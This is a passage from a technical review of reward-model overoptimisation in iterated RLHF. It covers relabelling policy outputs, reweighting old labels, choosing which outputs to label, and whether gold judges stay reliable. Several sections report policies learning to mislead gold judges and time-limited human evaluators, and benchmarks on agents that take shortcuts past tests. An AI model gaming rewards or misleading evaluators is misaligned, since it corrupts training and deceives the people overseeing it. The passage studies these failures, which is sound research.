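Collecting gold labels on the policy's own outputs usually helps, and in controlled experiments it reduces overoptimisation without eliminating it. The developer alternates between training the policy and retraining the reward model on labels for the policy's latest outputs. Gains shrink after a few rounds. Most experiments also change the number of labels or the training method, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from labelling newer outputs.

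Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, credit a 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues with gathering new preferences from the latest policy. Gathering new preferences addresses the problem that a fixed reward model becomes inaccurate as the policy changes, for which they cite the report on Llama 2, Meta's 2023 chat model. Bai and colleagues collected preferences repeatedly in 2022 because their reward model was unreliable on high-scoring responses, which were rare in its training data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes repeated updates to preference data and reward models as normal in production.

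### Four rounds of relabelling

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) is the most detailed study of overoptimisation in this loop. Each round had five steps.

1. The current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating training on human feedback.
2. Gold, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, marked the better response in each pair.
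3. The researchers trained a new proxy on these labels, in some configurations together with older ones. The proxy had 70 or 160 million parameters and always started from the same checkpoint.
4. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy on the proxy with 6,000 steps of PPO and a very weak KL penalty of 0.0001.
5. The new policy wrote the responses for the next round.

The experiments ran for four rounds and used eight random seeds for nearly every configuration. Every 300 steps, the proxy and gold reward models both scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions.

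In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the base model stayed above zero even at high divergences, however the researchers combined the labels. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but for most methods the gains flattened after about three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained in every configuration. Wolf and colleagues plot the gold scores and the remaining gap as curves, without giving exact values.

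Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, so they also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. They rescaled both to the same mean and variance and measured the distance between them using the maximum mean discrepancy. In every round, the distance grew again at high KL divergence, and it grew fastest in the first round. But this statistic ignores which response received which score. If three responses have gold scores of 1, 2 and 3 and proxy scores of 3, 1 and 2, the two distributions are identical although the rankings differ.

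### What to keep from earlier rounds

Wolf and colleagues found that keeping all past labels worked better than using only the newest 1,000 or a sample of 1,000 drawn equally from all rounds so far. The advantage was clearest at KL divergences between 50 and 200. The sample did slightly better than the newest labels alone, even though only about 250 of its labels in the fourth round came from the latest policy.

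Older labels probably remained useful because the policy restarted from the base model in this comparison. At the start of each round, the policy again wrote responses like those labelled in the first round, so the proxy still needed to judge them correctly. Keeping all the labels also gave the proxy 4,000 training pairs by the fourth round instead of 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, so some of the gain may come from having more data. Wolf and colleagues did not train a proxy on 4,000 labels from the base policy, which would have separated the two effects.

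Combining reward models from different rounds was less effective than keeping all the labels. The researchers tried averaging the scores of all past proxies, taking the lowest score, and averaging the proxies' weights into one model. With 70-million-parameter proxies, neither kind of averaging clearly beat using the latest proxy alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging scores and taking the lowest score both improved considerably and came close to keeping all the labels. However, these two methods require running every past proxy during policy training.

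The policy's starting point mattered too. Restarting from the base model each round was the most reliable choice, though it discards what the policy has learned. When the researchers continued training the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs, which limits how much later training can improve it.

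A compromise is to start partway between the previous round's starting and final weights:

$$\theta_k^{\text{init}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{init}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}.$$

Here $\theta_{k-1}$ is the policy at the end of the previous round, and $\eta$ sets how much of that round's change to keep. With $\eta = 0.5$, the new round starts with half of that change. Policies trained this way improved steadily from round to round, particularly with the larger proxy, but runs that had already overoptimised badly didn't recover.

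### Retraining without new labels

Several methods are meant to adapt the reward model to the current policy without new gold labels. In one of their methods, Lang and colleagues sample ten responses to each instruction and group those with the same meaning. If the largest group is big enough, they use a response from it as the preferred one and a response from another group as the rejected one. They add these synthetic pairs to the original labels, retrain the reward model, and train the policy again from its starting point.

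Human raters preferred the resulting policy to an older OpenAI model 57.4% of the time, compared with 55.1% for ordinary PPO. With 805 test instructions, this difference could easily be due to chance. The method assumes that the most common answer is the best, which is more plausible for factual questions than for stories.

Ackermann and colleagues tested their own implementation of it against their method of reweighting old labels. The weight of a labelled pair depends on how much likelier its two responses have become:

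$$w = \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)\,\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{init}}(y_r \mid x)}.$$

If both responses have become twice as likely, the pair's weight is 4. Gold's preference between two given responses doesn't depend on which policy wrote them, so it cancels out of the ratio and the old label remains valid. The table shows how often gold preferred each policy's responses to reference responses.

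| Task | Policy | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Synthetic pairs | Reweighted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 72.8% | 89.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | Not tested | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | Not tested | 79.8% |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |

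Synthetic pairs lowered the win rate in three of the four comparisons, although on summaries those policies also trained on a third fewer samples than the others. Reweighting helped in every comparison. It also raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4% when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model. Only the first row of the table averages several seeds. Much of the gain in that setting came from moving the reference point of the KL penalty, so the table probably overstates the value of reweighting itself.

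Reweighting also requires more old labels to keep the same error guarantee as the largest weight grows, and more computation can't replace them. The theoretical bound on the reward model's error is proportional to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so if the largest weight rises from 1 to 10, the developer needs about 100 times as many labels. The method also requires the probability of each labelled response under the policy that generated it. Nobody knows that probability for stories by Reddit users, so the method does not apply directly to the story labels.

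Ackermann and colleagues continued training the same policy after each refit and it kept improving, but this approach failed for Wolf and colleagues. The KL penalty may explain the difference. Ackermann and colleagues set it to 0.05, which was 500 times as strong as in Wolf and colleagues' work, so their policy was less likely to have overoptimised badly before the reward model changed. They also found that refitting every 100,000 samples worked better than every 25,000 or 50,000. PPO uses a separate network to predict rewards, which they reset at each refit, so frequent refits may leave it inaccurate for much of training.

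A reward model can also generate its own labels, but these add little information. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) repeatedly updated a reward model's final layer on preferences derived from the original reward model's scores. The resulting policies were only slightly better than those from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the paper attributes the small gain mainly to using the original model's scores as the source of preferences. Its full method, which also gives the reward model information from the policy, did consistently better.

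### Choosing which outputs to label

A small number of gold labels is more useful for training a reward model than for training the policy directly. In *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy wrote four responses to each of 16,800 prompts. A GPT model gave gold scores to between 400 and 4,800 of these responses. The researchers trained a second copy of Llama 2 on those scores and used it to score the rest. They then used DPO to train the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt.

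A judge trained on 1,700 gold labels labelled about 15,000 pairs, and the policy trained on those pairs gained more than one percentage point on both AlpacaEval 2 and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Training the policy directly on the same gold labels raised the results by less than 0.1.

They also tried to choose more informative responses to label. Their method represents each prompt as a point and selects a set $S$ that leaves no prompt far from a labelled one:

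$$S = \arg\min_{S'} \max_i \min_{j \in S'} \lVert f(x_i) - f(x_j) \rVert.$$

Suppose four prompts lie at 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line and the developer can label two. Choosing 1 and 10 leaves every prompt within 1 of a labelled prompt. A random pair has a 50% chance of leaving out the prompt at 10, which would then be at least 8 from the nearest labelled prompt. The table shows changes from the policy before DPO, in percentage points, averaged over nine runs.

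| Gold labels | Choice of prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU with five examples | MMLU with no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Random | +0.61 | −0.83 | +0.19 |
| 400 | Spread out | +0.70 | −0.90 | +0.02 |
| 1,200 | Random | +1.42 | +0.62 | +0.35 |
| 1,200 | Spread out | +0.85 | +0.79 | +0.35 |
| 1,700 | Random | +1.18 | +1.00 | +0.10 |
| 1,700 | Spread out | +1.33 | +1.26 | +0.54 |
| 4,800 | Random | +0.86 | +1.20 | −0.23 |
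| 4,800 | Spread out | +0.82 | +1.54 | +0.45 |

Spreading out the prompts helped on MMLU at the larger budgets, but most of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, which was typically about half a point. On AlpacaEval 2 and on MMLU without examples, gains generally declined beyond about 1,000 to 1,500 labels, even though the judge kept getting more accurate on held-out evaluations. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise in a weaker judge may prevent the policy from overoptimising. Given the variation between runs, the decline could also be due to chance.

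### What is one more label worth?

Labeling the policy's own outputs seems to help more than adding labels on old text, but nobody has measured by how much under equal conditions. One comparison by Wolf and colleagues comes close. Their proxy trained on only the newest labels had 1,000 training pairs in every round, but the policy trained against it was much better in the fourth round than in the first. The difference must come from which responses were labeled. But producing those responses took three earlier rounds and 3,000 more labels, so the comparison doesn't show what a developer with a fixed total budget should do.

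Chen and colleagues also compared 1,700 labels on the policy's outputs with about 3,000 labels on responses from an existing dataset. The policy's outputs, with spread-out prompts, gave larger gains on AlpacaEval 2 (1.33 points against 0.84) and on MMLU with five examples (1.26 against 0.02), but a slightly smaller gain on MMLU without examples (0.54 against 0.66). The existing responses were nearly all good, so the researchers had to discard most of them to balance the range of scores, which left only 200 for training. If they had known the rough scores in advance, they would have needed only 500 gold labels, including those for validation. Those 500 gave larger gains on all three measures than 400 labels on the policy's outputs. So the advantage of labeling the policy's outputs came partly from including both good and bad responses, which a developer can also do with existing text.

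The largest reported saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that compares four ways to collect up to 200,000 labels. The team trained 9-billion-parameter Gemma policies and simulated human choices with a reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

- In the offline method, the starting policy writes every response, and training of the policy begins only after gold has labelled them all.
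- In the periodic method, the latest policy writes the responses for each new block of 25,600 labels. The developer then retrains both models from their starting points on all the labels so far.
- In the online method, both models receive small updates after every 64 labels.
- The exploration method adds an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to the online method and uses it to choose which responses gold should compare.

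The exploration method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline method with 200,000. If a tenfold reduction held at every scale, one more label for the exploration method would be worth ten more for the offline method. By extrapolation, the researchers expect a thousandfold reduction at one million labels.

The tenfold figure is not the value of fresh labels alone, because the method also changes how the policy learns. Earlier online methods collapsed after a certain amount of training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small constant $\epsilon$ to the training signal for each response:

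$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon.$$

Here $p$ is the reward model's probability that response $y$ beats response $y'$. If $p$ is 0.7, the signals for the two responses are 0.2 and −0.2 without the constant $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ they would be 0.25 and −0.15, so training encourages the winner a little more than it discourages the loser. Choosing informative pairs also adds to the saving. The periodic method would be the fairest comparison with the offline one, since they differ mainly in which policy writes the responses. Asghari and colleagues note that its advantage grows as the blocks get smaller, but the developer must then retrain both models more times.

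### When retraining is not enough

Fresh labels can't fix a reward model that is too simple to represent the gold preferences. Suppose the gold labels favor answers of about 300 words, but the reward model can learn only "longer is better" or "shorter is better". From labels on short answers, it learns that longer is better, and the policy starts writing very long answers. If the developer then retrains the reward model on only the newest labels, it learns that shorter is better, and the policy goes back to very short answers. This cycle can repeat indefinitely.

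Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can even reinforce the errors a policy exploits. The policy's outputs determine what the reward model learns next, but ordinary policy training treats the reward model as fixed. They derive a correction to the reward that accounts for this influence. For a reward model trained by squared error to match gold's scores, it works out as

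$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + h(x,y)\,\big(g(x,y) - r(x,y)\big),$$

where $r$ is the proxy score, $g$ is the gold score, and $h$ measures how strongly retraining on this response would affect the scores of the policy's responses in general. Suppose $h$ is 0.5 for two responses. One has a proxy score of 8 and a gold score of 4, and the other has a proxy score of 5 and a gold score of 7. Ordinary training favours the first by three points, but after the correction both score 6.

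The correction needs gold scores that the developer usually doesn't have, so Gauthier and colleagues use an approximation that doesn't need them. They report that it prevented collapse in small simulations and with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In the small simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the gold scores. Wolf and colleagues saw steady improvement without the correction, but only in some configurations. Restarting from the base model may have helped them by keeping one policy's exploits out of the next round.

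There is also no general guarantee that the loop settles down, meaning that retraining on the new policy's outputs leaves the reward model unchanged. Wolf and colleagues point to a theorem that guarantees steady progress towards such a point, but only if small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's outputs. PPO doesn't generally meet that condition.

Retraining may also fail to remove some exploits that the developer has already identified. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues had a language model read the policy's outputs during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. A judge then applied the penalties to every output. In counselling and creative writing, the penalties let training continue for longer before results on outside benchmarks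 declined. They still helped after the researchers had retrained the reward model on the habits they had found.

### Cost and delay

With human labellers, training has to pause while each batch is labelled. At the Skywork annotators' rate of 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, labelling one of Wolf and colleagues' rounds would take two to four days. The 20,000 labels in the DeepMind experiment would take seven to ten weeks, with more than 300 pauses in training. Collecting 200,000 offline labels would take 67 to 100 weeks, so the online approach would still be much faster if the tenfold reduction in labels holds with human labellers. Lang and colleagues add that keeping label quality high over such a long period takes considerable work.

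The approach also requires more compute. Four rounds took Wolf and colleagues about 35 hours on one high-end GPU for each seed and configuration, plus 18 hours to score the results with gold, even though their models were tiny by current standards.

Labelling new outputs also helps only if the gold labels are correct. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the deceptive refusals had high gold scores, so adding gold labels for them would have trained the reward model to score them highly too.

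## Does a higher gold score mean a better policy?

A higher gold score means a better policy only if gold scores are as reliable on the new responses as they were on the old ones. Few researchers have checked this, and their results so far give reasons to doubt it.

Let $G(\pi)$ be a policy's average gold score and $H(\pi)$ the average score it would get from the people gold stands in for. The difference, $E(\pi) = G(\pi) - H(\pi)$, is the amount by which gold overrates the policy. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, the gain from training is

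$$G(\pi) - G(\pi_0) = \big[H(\pi) - H(\pi_0)\big] + \big[E(\pi) - E(\pi_0)\big].$$

Suppose the gold score rises from 5 to 8, while people's scores would rise only from 5 to 6. One point of the gain is real, and the other two come from errors in the gold score.

A reward model tuned on gold labels can learn the mistakes in those labels, and a policy that exploits those mistakes will also get a high gold score. An untuned reward model with different mistakes would not raise the gold score in this way, so part of the measured benefit of tuning may not be real.

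Researchers usually measure how often gold agrees with people on ordinary responses. The story gold, for example, matched 79% of the Reddit votes on human-written stories. Agreement can also fall sharply from one test set to another. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune its prompt, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. If the 15 were among the 54, the judge matched the labels on 16 of the other 39.

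### A second opinion on the stories

For their second opinion on some of the finished stories, Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a much larger model from the same family as gold, as the judge. In two settings, both with a 4-billion-parameter policy, they took the snapshot with the highest gold score from each of the answer-only and reasoning runs, and had the judge compare the two policies' stories for 40 random prompts. They did not tell the judge which policy had written which story. They instructed it to consider originality, coherence and writing quality, among other things, and not to favour length.

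The last column of the table gives the win rate that the gold ratings imply for the same snapshots.

| Size of the training judge | Wins for the answer-only judge's policy | 95% interval | Implied by gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 28.5–57.8% | 69% |
| 14B | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 47.0–75.8% | 82% |
| Both | 42 of 80 (52.5%) | 41.7–63.1% | 75% |

The result doesn't show which policies write better. The second judge gave the answer-only judges' policies 42 wins in 80 comparisons, and they would have needed at least 49 for the interval to exclude 50%. The result is more informative about the size of their lead, because the gold ratings imply about 60 wins. The gold ratings are uncertain too, and the lower ends of their intervals imply a win rate of about 62%, or 50 wins, so the two judges may not conflict. Still, the second judge's comparisons show no sign of the large lead in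 the gold ratings.

The second judge was also an answer-only Qwen3 model, which would tend to make it agree with gold more often. But it used different criteria, and it judged each pair in only one order, so some of its verdicts may reflect which story came first.

### Ninety-four per cent of stories with the same opening

The gold ratings also did not reflect a lack of variety. When Raychev and colleagues trained a 4B policy with a 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line when its gold score peaked. These stories also repeated lines more often than those from the matching run with a reasoning judge, although both policies converged on a narrow style. This was the setting where the second judge slightly preferred the reasoning judge's policy, but nobody has tested whether the repetition was the reason.

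Gold compares two stories for one prompt at a time, so even if every verdict is correct, its rating can't show that the policy opens about nine in ten stories with the same line. Someone who had already read nine of the policy's stories would probably think less of the tenth than someone who read it alone.

### Do tuned judges fall back on older preferences?

Raychev and colleagues suggest that tuned judges may revert to their original models' preferences on unfamiliar text. Gold and the answer-only judges started from related Qwen3 models and give their verdicts in the same way, so they might revert to similar preferences and agree for reasons unrelated to the Reddit votes. Gold could then favour the answer-only judges' policies even if those policies were no better.

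Nobody has tested this hypothesis. The proposed comparison of gold with the original Qwen3-32B would have to control for the order of the stories and for unreadable verdicts. Agreement could also be higher on the policy's late stories just because those pairs have more obvious winners. A judge from another model family would help to separate the explanations, since its agreement with the original Qwen3-32B should also rise if the pairs have become easier. Even a clear result would show only that gold's ratings of the late stories were less influenced by the votes, not that the stories were worse.

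Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) provide the closest existing evidence in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Among ten leading reward models, those built on Google's Gemma models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher than those built on Meta's Llama models did, and words about individual achievement, such as "success", lower.

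Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same preference data and settings for both. The difference between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, and a Qwen-based model still differed from both after 100,000. The story judges were trained on only about 22,000 pairs, so some of their original preferences could easily have remained.

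However, the experiment used scalar reward models to score single words. It shows that inherited preferences can persist after fine-tuning, but not that they grow stronger as a policy's outputs become less like the labelled text.

### High scores from a second judge

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the policies that gold rated highest had learned to mislead it instead of answering better. The researchers rewrote gold's instructions several times to target this behaviour, but gold still failed to detect it.

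The high scores carried over to Arena-Hard v2, a public benchmark with different prompts and, in this test, GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table compares two Llama-3.1-8B policies trained on reasoning judges with two far more capable models.

| Policy | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a 4B judge that scores responses | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Trained on an 8B judge that compares responses | 90.8% | 86.2% |
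| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |

Both trained policies beat Gemini 2.5 on creative writing, and the second nearly matched o3 on both parts of the benchmark. Neither result reflects real ability, because both policies also misled GPT-4.1. Policies that started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B scored lower on the benchmark.

A second judge is therefore a weak check if it makes the same mistakes as gold. Suppose half of all policies with high gold scores are real improvements, and a second judge approves 90% of those. If it also approves 20% of the others, its approval raises the probability of a real improvement from 50% to 82%. If it approves 80% of the others because it shares gold's weaknesses, the probability rises only to 53%. OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so the benchmark scores don't show whether a judge from another developer would have done better.

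Judges from different developers can share mistakes too. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents take illegitimate shortcuts, used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 to decide whether an agent had done so, and the two agreed on 93.6% of runs. People also labelled a small set of deliberately difficult cases. The two judges agreed with each other on 23 of these, and their shared verdict matched the human label on 18. So few difficult cases are weak evidence of the judges' overall accuracy, but the five mismatches show that two models can agree and both be wrong.

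### When people are the gold standard

Human gold labels don't reflect the preferences of a particular language model, but people also make mistakes, especially when they have little time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training a policy affected these mistakes. They used PPO to train one policy to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct and ten minutes to judge a program.

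Correct answers were available for every question, so the researchers could compare human approval with correctness. For the passages, they tried a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one trained on human judgements of the same task. For programming, they approximated human checking by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
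|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so a developer who relied on these evaluators would have seen progress where there was almost none. The evaluators used the full three minutes on passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, so they were not careless. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues used correctness as the reward, the policies did improve, and their wrong answers misled people much less often.

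In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what these results show about ordinary training. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the passage task never saw the passage and so could reward only arguments that sounded plausible. The policy saw only the beginning of each passage, and GPT-4o judged that in 86 to 88% of examples this was not enough to answer the question.

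Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they removed the passage again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing passage explains most of the difference in accuracy, but the older model or its prompting must also have contributed to the original decline. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the other two settings.

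*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen, Zhong and colleagues. They argue that developers with limited computing power often shorten inputs. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who can't check a long text in the time available.

Nobody has contradicted the measured rise in human errors for the policies in the original study. People disagree about how often normal training would produce such policies, and the critique makes the passage results much weaker evidence on that question. It weakens the programming result less. Roughly a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the programming effect.

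The study also shows that human judgements depend on the conditions in which people make them. Groups of three to five people with no time limit supplied the correct answers about the passages, while the evaluators whose errors rose had three minutes each. A quick human judgement is itself a proxy for the one people would reach with more time.

### When an imperfect gold is good enough

A learned gold model can still answer some research questions well. Gao and colleagues treat gold as correct by definition, so overoptimisation in their design shows that the proxy no longer tracks the judgement it was meant to learn, even if people would disagree with gold. A rising gold score is harder to interpret because it can come from a real improvement or from a mistake that gold and the proxy share.

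Comparisons between policies can also survive errors in gold. For two policies,

$$G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2) = \big[H(\pi_1) - H(\pi_2)\big] + \big[E(\pi_1) - E(\pi_2)\big].$$

If gold overrates both policies by two points, the difference between their scores is still correct. The comparison is more likely to mislead when one policy's reward model resembles gold more than the other's does. In the story experiments, comparisons between answer-only judges of different sizes are probably less prone to this problem than comparisons between answer-only and reasoning judges, because gold was an answer-only judge.

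*AlpacaFarm* (2023) tested whether conclusions from simulated feedback also hold for human feedback. Its simulated annotators were 13 combinations of language models and prompts, and the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. They trained policies with several methods on simulated labels and graded them with simulated annotators, then repeated the process with human labels and human graders. The two resulting rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 across 11 systems, including some existing models the researchers had not trained, and 0.94 across only the systems they had trained.

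The agreement between the rankings depended on how the researchers simulated people. A single GPT-4 annotator matched the human majority at least as often as the pool of 13 annotators did, but it was much more consistent than people. With human or pooled labels, policies improved and then declined as optimisation continued, but with the single GPT-4 annotator they never declined. That annotator also rated choosing the best of 1,024 responses far above PPO, contrary to the human results. A researcher who chose the source of gold labels by its agreement with people would have missed the overoptimisation.

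*AlpacaFarm* attributes part of the human decline to inconsistent labels, which produce a less accurate reward model. Inconsistency can't be the only cause of overoptimisation, because Gao and colleagues observed it with perfectly consistent labels.

### Checking a finished policy

Human ratings of the finished policy are the most direct check, and they cost far less than human feedback throughout training. *AlpacaFarm* paid $242 for people to compare one model's answers to 805 instructions with a reference model's. That many comparisons would detect a true win rate of 55% about four times in five. Rating stories would cost more because they take longer to read. The ratings should cover late snapshots as well as the one with the highest gold score, because gold's errors may grow as training continues. On factual tasks, raters need enough time and the relevant source material.

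Reading a sample of outputs takes even less effort. Liu and colleagues found the same misleading behaviour throughout the 100 examples they inspected. A behaviour that appears in only 5% of responses has a 99.4% chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of 100, though the reader must still recognise it.

Judges from other model families can help a developer choose which outputs to read. When such a judge disagrees with gold, one of them has probably misjudged the response. Agreement is weaker evidence, so people should also read some responses that every judge rates highly.

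Verifiable tasks provide a score that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. They can also show whether the training method works at all, as in Wang's control experiment, which rewarded correct answers to GSM8K problems. But the checks must be thorough. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking in programming, found several programs that passed hidden tests through shortcuts instead of solving the general problem. For stories, a program can check only explicit requirements, such as a word limit, so passing is little evidence that the writing is good.

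One simple measure of repetition across prompts is the probability that two randomly chosen stories from a policy share an opening line. If 94% of stories open with the same line, that probability is at least 88%. Comparing it with the starting policy's probability on the same prompts would show how much of the repetition came from training.
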